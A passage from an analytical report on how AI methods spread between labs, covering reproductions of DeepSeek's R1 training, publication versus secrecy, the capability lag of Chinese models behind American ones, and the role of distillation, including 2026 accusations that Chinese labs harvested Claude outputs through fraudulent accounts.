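R1's training method spread even faster than V3's architecture, at least in small experiments. Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which started from V3 as it was before post-training and learned to reason purely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The method needed no human-written examples of reasoning, and anyone with a decent open model and some maths problems could try it.

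Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced R1-Zero's most striking behaviour on a toy problem, in a project called TinyZero. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a number puzzle for less than $30, and it learned to check and revise its own attempts. The project didn't produce a generally useful reasoning model.

A larger attempt showed that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO, a training method based on DeepSeek's GRPO, with its code and data. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for which DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. With plain GRPO, the model scored only 30%. After several changes, including one that stopped the model from settling too early on a few ways of answering, it reached 50% with half as many training steps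 as DeepSeek had used. They beat DeepSeek's published result about two months after R1's release.

Even so, 50% is far below the 79.8% that DeepSeek reported for the full R1, which is about 20 times as large as the Qwen model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also set out to reproduce all of R1's training in a project called Open-R1. By May 2025 it had matched one of DeepSeek's small reasoning models, but it did so through distillation (training on R1's outputs), which is much easier than reproducing R1's training. These projects confirmed that the method works, but they did not reproduce R1 at full scale.

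Large American labs needed R1's method less. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1, and it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for its later model o3. Amodei considered R1 essentially a replication of o1, and much less interesting as engineering than V3. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of his essay, *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, asked whether R1-Zero's approach had already been obvious to the big labs or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down, but nobody outside those labs can say. Nvidia, however, had no equivalent of o1 and adopted GRPO for the Nemotron 3 family. It trained on all kinds of tasks at once because it found that training in stages often damaged some abilities.

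### What closed labs don't reveal

The labs with the largest training systems are mostly those that disclose the least about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think advances at frontier labs now spread mainly when employees change companies.

Outsiders can only infer adoption inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Amodei writes that Anthropic took notice of V3 when it came out, and he praises its compact key-value cache and unusually extensive use of mixture of experts as innovations. A company that noticed such methods would probably test them. But he doesn't say whether Anthropic used them, and he had reasons to be polite about V3's engineering while denying that it was a breakthrough.

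The open gpt-oss model is a poor guide to OpenAI's best models. OpenAI knew that competitors would study the model, so it may have left out whatever it most wanted to protect. The model also has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, half a year before V3, which suggests that OpenAI assembled most of the data, and perhaps chose much of the design, before V3 existed.

Leading labs had ample compute to test DeepSeek's methods. In theory, a system with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could repeat all the published experiments behind DeepSeek's five innovations on Barnett's list in under four hours. The experiments would take longer in practice because many have to run one after another, but a lab of that size could easily test all five innovations and keep the useful ones. The leading labs therefore probably either adopted V3's best ideas during 2025 or tested them and preferred their own.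 Either way, DeepSeek would have lost its advantage, as Nesov predicted, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

### Publication against secrecy

A published method is easy to copy because rivals can learn from the paper which ideas worked and skip the failed experiments. DeepSeek went further in February 2025 and released much of the software it used for 8-bit arithmetic, latent attention and communication between experts. Copying takes longer when a paper is less complete, as the DAPO team's trouble with plain GRPO shows. The missing details delayed that capable group perhaps by weeks, but not by years.

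For a compute-poor lab that wants to stay level with a richer one, the delay matters enormously. If rivals obtain each of its methods after a fixed number of months, the lab's own methods have to improve at this rate to keep a constant advantage:

yearly gain needed = advantage^(12 ÷ months until rivals have the method)

| Months until rivals have the method | Yearly gain needed to stay 10x ahead | Yearly gain needed to stay 30x ahead |
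|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000x | 27,000x |
| 7 | 52x | 340x |
| 12 | 10x | 30x |
| 24 | 3.2x | 5.5x |

Most estimates of progress across the field lie between 3x and 20x a year. With a seven-month delay, a single lab would have to progress faster than nearly all of these estimates to keep its methods 10x ahead. With two years of secrecy, an ordinary rate of progress would be enough, provided the lab sustained it without help and its rivals found nothing themselves. Neither condition is realistic, but the table shows why secrecy should appeal to a lab like DeepSeek.

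Labs probably can't keep a method secret for two years. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and didn't explain how it had trained the model, but DeepSeek still released R1 four months after o1's preview. Amodei attributes this partly to how little labs were then spending on the kind of reinforcement learning used for these models, which meant several companies could afford to make large gains quickly. He expected that to end as spending rose. A method might stay secret for longer if rediscovering it took a billion-dollar training run. A dataset might too, because it is harder to infer from a model's behaviour than a training method is.

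Secrecy also has drawbacks for the lab that chooses it. If DeepSeek had hidden V3's design, Moonshot couldn't have built K2 on it, and DeepSeek couldn't have learned from what Moonshot and Nvidia changed. Chinese labs are short of chips, and sharing methods keeps them from using scarce compute to repeat each other's experiments. But American labs read the same papers, and a closed lab can use everything its open rivals publish while keeping the gains from its own methods to itself.

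Some companies in the United States also have a commercial interest in openness. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies can train and run good models, which may be why it publishes its training recipes and much of its training data. In July 2026, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, shared an open letter in which 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

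The best argument for secrecy is the risk of misuse. Publishing a 10x efficiency gain cuts the cost of every capability that depends on it, including dangerous ones, and the publisher can't take it back. Pilz and colleagues accept that misuse is one reason, along with competition, for frontier labs to withhold their advances. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how efficient those labs are, and without that knowledge a government can't tell how far behind a rival country is or how soon smaller developers will reach a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues recommend that large developers share information about their models with governments, which would avoid giving the methods to everyone else.

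## How quickly do labs with less compute match a frontier model?

Chinese labs have taken about seven months on average to match the best American models, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Estimates of the lag range from six weeks to more than eight months, depending on the tests and on whether one measures back from a Chinese model to the American model it matches or forward from an American model until a Chinese one matches it. In early December 2026, eight months after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, no Chinese lab appeared to have an equivalent. The lag is short mainly because frontier models improve so fast that even a sixteenfold lead in compute is worth only about a year.

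### Looking backward and looking forward

Capability lag is the time between a leader's model and a follower's model reaching the same level of capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter author scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two versions. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's latest one. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to match the leader's latest model, so it is usually a forecast.

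The two lags are equal if both sides improve steadily at the same pace. If the leader suddenly makes a large advance, the forward-looking lag immediately gets longer. The backward-looking lag doesn't change, because the follower's latest model still matches the same older model from the leader.

Labs also release models only every few weeks or months, so the lag changes even when no lab speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI measures capability with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached 145.3 points. Google had released a model with 144.0 points in March and OpenAI had released o3, with 146.8 points, in April, so the backward-looking lag was three to four months. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek then released three more leading models that scored between 144.6 and 145.3. When the last of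 these, DeepSeek-V3.2, came out on 1 December, American models had been at that level for about eight months.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-235B is 141.9 to 148.4. The best American score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 1.4 points a month. At that rate, a three-point error in a model's score changes the estimated lag by about two months.

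### How the choice of benchmark changes the lag

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. On CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and a statistical fit finds the values that best explain which models solved which tasks:

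probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's.

The two estimates disagree because V4's lag varies by test. V4 scored 97% on one set of competition maths problems, against 92% for Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% against 60% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that the developers can't freely see. A comparison based only on school competition maths would have shown hardly any lag. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two months because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, though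 giving cybersecurity a fifth of the total weight is still a judgement.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, raised the same problem. scaling01 calculates a backward-looking lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. K3's strengths were agent tasks and short programming tasks, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, 24 tested vision or agents, none tested cybersecurity, and none tested advanced mathematics on its own.

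The gap between two models on the same benchmark can depend on whether they can use tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 without tools, compared with 56.3 for Claude Opus 5. With search and code execution, it scored 63.9 to Opus's 63.6, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. DeepSeek's model apparently contains less knowledge but is good at finding information, which may be enough for many users.

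A small lead in score can also take a long time to make up if the scale is compressed. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to MeriTalk, but that lead can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the score rises.

### What the delay consists of

A follower has to work out what the leader did, test it, train a model and release it. Epoch AI suggests that the training run alone takes about three months, during which the leader keeps improving. With a seven-month lag, that leaves four months for the other steps.

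Some of this work can overlap. A lab can pre-train its next model before it knows which rival it will match, then add new methods in post-training. Knowing that something is possible also speeds up the search for a way to do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. When DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, it published little about how the system worked, but a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months.

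The delay between training a model and releasing it is the hardest to see, because almost everyone dates models by their public release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. American labs seem to hold their best models back longer than Chinese labs do, partly for safety testing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to the seven-month gap. The resulting nine months is probably a better estimate of the gap between the models the labs have, though seven months is better for the models the public can use.

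### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

The longest series is Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models on the ECI. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date but behind the leading American ones. CAISI's series shows an American lead of roughly eight months in general, so V4's lag was typical.

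Open models, whose weights anyone can download, look closer to the frontier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), another Epoch AI analysis, covers January to May 2026. It isn't strictly a comparison between countries, but most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The October 2025 edition found a lag of three months, so by this measure the lag was growing slightly. In the 2026 analysis, the average difference in score was 8 points, which is nearly six months of progress at the 2024–25 pace. Either progress at the frontier had sped up or the four-month figure understates how far behind the open models were.

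In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind frontier models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports these figures and finds the institute's July 2026 tests of K3 consistent with them.

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that open models match each generation of closed ones in half the time the previous generation took. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long an open model took to match the first important closed model of each, using four or so benchmarks typical of the period:

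- Early scaling: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after its release.
- Reasoning: an update of DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
- Agents: Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six.

The last step is a halving only if one starts from Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. Three eras are also very few data points, and the benchmarks were partly a matter of taste. More importantly, the first model of an era soon stops being the best. When the R1 update matched o1, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already ahead. If the halving continued, open models would match the first model of the next era within two or three months, which is about as long as one training run. Cloutier and colleagues add that K3 outscores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but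 that they still prefer Fable for daily work.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average, 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models, ECI | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, by July 2026 | Open models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
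| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | First closed models of the agent era | 4.8 and 6 |

The low outlier comes from the index that gives the most weight to what Chinese labs do best. Without that index, broad measures for 2026 put the lag at four to eight months, with the higher end more likely on tests that the developers haven't seen. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, estimates six and a half months.

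### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. R1 is the best-known example of a lab coming close to a frontier model with about a tenth of the compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is right.

Whether R1 matched o1 is less clear. It scored 12.1 points lower on the reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, on a scale where the best model of the era scores 100. R1's May 2025 update closed this gap and gained 2.4 points on the ECI, with about the same training compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The lag behind o1 was therefore four months for a nearly equal model and eight and a half months for an equal one.

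DeepSeek was also unusually well placed to match o1 quickly. Most of R1's compute went into pre-training V3, which DeepSeek would have done anyway. Since an early R1 model had helped to train V3, DeepSeek must have had a working reasoning model within about three and a half months of o1's preview. It may have started working on reasoning before it had seen o1. A lab that needs a much larger base model to match its rival should expect to take longer.

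### From Claude Mythos Preview to a Chinese equivalent

Mythos Preview is a harder test because it was a large advance and few people could use it. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 for selected partners, who used it to find security flaws in their software. It could discover vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. A comparable model, Claude Fable 5, became available to the public in June. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI score at about 161 (range 158 to 166) by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

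When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, many people thought it had caught up with the frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages, and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general comparison of text answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

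Broader tests didn't support this. K3's preliminary ECI score was 155.5, and even the top of its range, 158.2, barely reached the bottom of the range for Mythos. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the frontier and guessed six.

The cyber tests matter most here because Mythos was alarming for its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the best open model for cyber tasks, and with the most capable American models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

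| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full control of the target program, out of 41 attempts | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

On a broader exploit development score that gives credit for partial progress, K3 got 32% and GLM-5.2 got 24%. K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the network had no defenders. So K3 could already do some of what had made Mythos worrying, but much less reliably.

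In July, scaling01 extrapolated ECI trends to predict when Chinese models would reach 161 points. The trend for all Chinese frontier models gave 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The individual trends for Moonshot and Zhipu gave 23 and 31 December 2026, though Zhipu's steep trend was especially uncertain. The predicted forward-looking lag of eleven months is roughly twice K3's backward-looking lag of about five months.

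By late November the frontier had advanced again. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of that gap exists because the index added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. In early December, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model as good as Mythos only "within months", so the lag was by then at least eight months from Mythos's launch and more than nine from the date Anthropic's staff got it. None of the forecasts for December or later had been proven wrong yet.

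Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep believing China is about to catch up, even though the ECI has consistently shown that it isn't. The reaction to K3 fits that description well, although the people K3 impressed were right about web pages.

### What a seven-month lag implies about efficiency

A lag can be turned into a rate at which training gets cheaper. If a follower matches a model with less compute some months later, and the compute needed falls at a constant rate, then:

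yearly fall in compute needed = compute gap^(12 ÷ lag in months)

With a lag of seven months, a 10x gap implies that the compute needed falls by about 52x a year, and a 30x gap implies about 340x. Most estimates of the actual rate lie between 3x and 20x, so something in this calculation must be off. It assumes that:

- the follower's model is as good as the leader's in general, not only on popular benchmarks;
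- the leader used its compute as efficiently as anyone could at the time;
- the follower found or copied the whole saving during those seven months;
- the gap is between the two models that match, not between the two labs' current models.

The last one is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the leader's current model took ten times as much compute as the follower's, and the leader's training compute grows 5x a year. The follower has just matched a seven-month-old model, which took about 2.6 times less compute than the leader's current one. The compute gap between the matching models is therefore only 3.9x, so the compute needed has fallen by about 10x a year, instead of the 52x a year calculated from the gap between current models. If the gap between current models is 30x, the same correction lowers the rate from 340x a year to 68x. The 10x rate agrees with Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic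 progress with post-training included, but 68x would still be hard to believe for models at this level.

The o1 case avoids this mistake because it compares the two matching models directly. But its result depends heavily on the date chosen. A tenfold saving over the 4.25 months to the first R1 is a rate of more than 600x a year, while the same saving over the 8.5 months to the version that fully matched o1 is 26x a year. If OpenAI used only half as much compute for o1 as Epoch AI guesses, the lower rate falls to about 10x a year.

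### Why the lag has stayed short

A compute lead is worth surprisingly little time. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. For that to be right, the effective compute of the leading models has to grow about 13x a year, because 13 months of growth at that rate makes 16x. If both sides grow equally fast, the general rule is:

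expected lag in months = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Compute gap | Lag if effective compute grows 13x a year | Lag if it grows 30x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 11 months | 8 months |
| 16x | 13 months | 10 months |
| 30x | 16 months | 12 months |
| 100x | 22 months | 16 months |

The 30x column combines 5x annual growth in training compute with a 6x gain from better methods. A lab can therefore have much less compute and still lag by under a year, so a lag that short isn't evidence that the lab has found a way to compensate for the compute gap.

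The actual lag of seven months is still shorter than 13 months. At 13x a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 4.5x in effective compute. Chinese labs must then have narrowed the 16x gap by a factor of about 3.6 through advantages that American labs don't share, which is much less than the 16x they would need to catch up fully.

ChinaTalk calls these advantages "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Followers can copy methods the leader has already proved, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and train on the leader's outputs. Training on outputs is probably the largest advantage, and the Institute for Progress credits it with about half of the 13 months. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

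Chinese labs also had more good chips than the export controls were supposed to allow. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) attributes their success to smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres as well as to talent and copying. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. If that is right, the short lag partly results from weak enforcement and is less informative about what a lab could do with only Chinese chips.

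Epoch AI explains more simply that the lag hasn't changed much because the overall compute gap probably hasn't either. It also notes that reasoning models gave an unusually large gain in efficiency while labs were still working out how to build them. A new method of that kind can bring a follower close to the leader for a while.

### Whether the lag will widen

The case for a longer lag rests mostly on compute. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and Epoch AI thinks the lag is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, who suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. Tang's company would be among those falling behind, so he has no obvious reason to flatter its rivals, though a company short of chips may want its government to know about the shortage.

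Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a larger lead than this, of 12 to 24 months by 2028, if it stopped chip smuggling, offshore renting of compute and the copying of American models' outputs. It expects the extra compute to speed up American research as well as training. Anthropic would gain commercially from all of these policies, so its forecast needs checking against other numbers. With effective compute growing 13x a year, a 12-month lead requires a gap of 13x, which is less than the American labs' existing lead in compute. A 24-month lead would require a gap of about 170x. A 12-month lead is therefore plausible if followers could no longer borrow from the leaders, but a 24-month lead would require a far larger compute gap or a large speed-up in research that only American labs had.

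At that rate of growth, doubling the compute gap adds only about three months to the time a lab needs to catch up. If AI systems speed up research for everyone, the same gap will take even less time to close, because every lab's effective compute will grow faster.

In November 2026 there were some early signs that the lag was growing. Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it could no longer get as many advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware estimates that restrictions on chips and copying could raise the lag to nine months. But BIS had only just issued its rule on remote access, and models released in November had mostly finished training before then, so they don't reflect its full effect. Models from mid-2027 will be a much better test.

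Other trends suggest that Chinese models are catching up. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 if both trends continued, but the ECI trends never crossed. The November scores make the 2027 projection look doubtful. The halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe also can't continue for long unless Chinese labs start training the next generation of models before they have seen the American ones.

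The difference in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has risen 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The best score used to rise about 5 points in seven months and now rises about 10. A government worried about a particular dangerous capability can still expect China to have it seven to twelve months after the United States. But during those months, the difference between the two countries' best models may be about twice as large as in 2023.

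## How much of the catching up comes from training on a stronger model's outputs?

Training on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, may give labs that are catching up the equivalent of three or four times their own compute. This is an educated guess, because the careful experiments use small models and only a few tests. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese labs of distilling American models on a huge scale. American labs have since tightened access, but there is little evidence so far that this has lengthened the lag.

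### Learning from a model's answers

In the original sense of the word, a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. If the larger model gives "therefore" a 70% chance and "so" a 20% chance, the small one learns both numbers. A company that pays for access to a rival's model sees only the text that comes out. *SODA* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to fine-tune on that text. The follower sends the stronger model a large set of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to make those answers more probable. For an answer of n tokens, the training reduces this quantity:

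loss = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ)

Here qᵢ is the probability that the follower's model gives to the answer's i-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Followers also use stronger models to grade their own model's answers, write practice tasks and clean up existing data. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that most of this is fairly benign and that such synthetic data may be the most useful tool AI researchers have.

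Distillation favours followers because the leading lab has no stronger model to learn from. The leader can distil its own best model into cheaper ones, as OpenAI does with its "mini" models, but this mostly lowers the cost of existing capabilities. Lambert mentions a partial exception, which is that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point better than its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. American labs that aren't at the frontier can also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the start-up Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model.

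### What R1's answers did for smaller models

The best-documented experiment is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's engineers fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI puts the total at about 4 billion tokens. For the model with 32 billion parameters, one pass over the data takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

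Pre-training the same model took about 4,500 times as much compute, if Alibaba used the 18 trillion tokens that Cloutier and colleagues report for the 72-billion-parameter version. The compute column below is based on the same assumption for every Qwen model.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training FLOP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
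| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Epoch AI says that DeepSeek used R1's full probabilities in this experiment, but the paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. A rival could therefore do something similar through a model's interface, except that DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, and American labs hide most of their models' reasoning.

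The saving depends heavily on the test. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 80.2 on MATH and 44.6 on GPQA for Alibaba's own version of Qwen2.5 32B, which had not learned from R1. The distilled 1.5B model beats the MATH score with about 21 times less pre-training compute, but beating the GPQA score takes the distilled 7B model, which saves less than 5x. Epoch AI likewise finds larger savings on MATH, where they reach multiple orders of magnitude, than on GPQA, where they are several-fold. A small model can probably learn methods for solving competition problems from worked solutions, while graduate-level science questions also require facts that it has to learn in pre-training. Some of the saving also comes from the distilled models' longer reasoning, which takes more compute every time someone uses them.

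The students' results in the table are less impressive when compared with R1's. The 32B model took about as much pre-training compute as R1's base model and still scored lower on all three tests. The saving from distillation was in reinforcement learning. The same 32B base model scored 47.0 on AIME when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps, compared with 72.6 after distillation.

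Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result, with reinforcement learning beating distillation in almost every case they tried. The most likely reason is that their teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is much weaker than R1. Their best results came from distillation followed by reinforcement learning, although they could test this only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Distillation widened the range of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably.

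Gains from training on commercial models' outputs are also uneven. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The Llama model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. On the harder MATH set, it scored 12% to 16% with worked answers and 11% with final answers alone. The starting score on the school maths problems was so low that some of the gain there probably came from learning to answer in the expected format.

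### From single tests to a general saving

Olmo 3 gives a rough upper limit on how much compute distillation saves across many tests. Its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, trained the 32-billion-parameter version on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B. Because the models are the same size, Olmo 3 also used about a sixth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI treats this 6x saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because the developers also made many other improvements that must have helped.

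Epoch AI also writes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap. Qwen 3 did better on nine of the 16 tests in their main comparison, including GPQA, where it scored 67.3 to Olmo's 57.5. The 6x looks too high for two other reasons. Qwen 3 learned from over 1,000 tokens per parameter, and at that point more text improves a model only slightly, so a model can train on much less and perform nearly as well. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to make the synthetic data, which Lambert reports included millions of GPU hours on the Frontier supercomputer, plus cloud credits. Training the model itself took about 1.4 million H100 hours, so distillation may have moved much of the computation elsewhere instead of eliminating it, though that is why it appeals to a lab that is short of chips.

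OpenAI's mini models are weaker evidence. Based on their speed, Epoch AI thinks they could have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But fewer parameters don't necessarily mean less training compute, and the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests.

From this evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation shrinks a 10x compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If that factor is three, the gap falls to about 3.3x. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation makes up for about half of a 13-month lead. That lead rests on a 16x compute gap, so half of it on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 4. This is slightly more than the 3.6x by which Chinese labs seem to have narrowed the gap through all their advantages together. Either the estimate is a little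 high or distillation accounts for nearly all of the narrowing. The second is hard to believe because these labs also use many published methods.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. The token counts below use Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

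| Company | Exchanges | Possible tokens | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched particular employees. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting outputs. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

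OpenAI made similar accusations in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare reports that Google described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the government's most detailed public account so far. According to Defense One (2026), the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the three companies Anthropic had accused, and alleged that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

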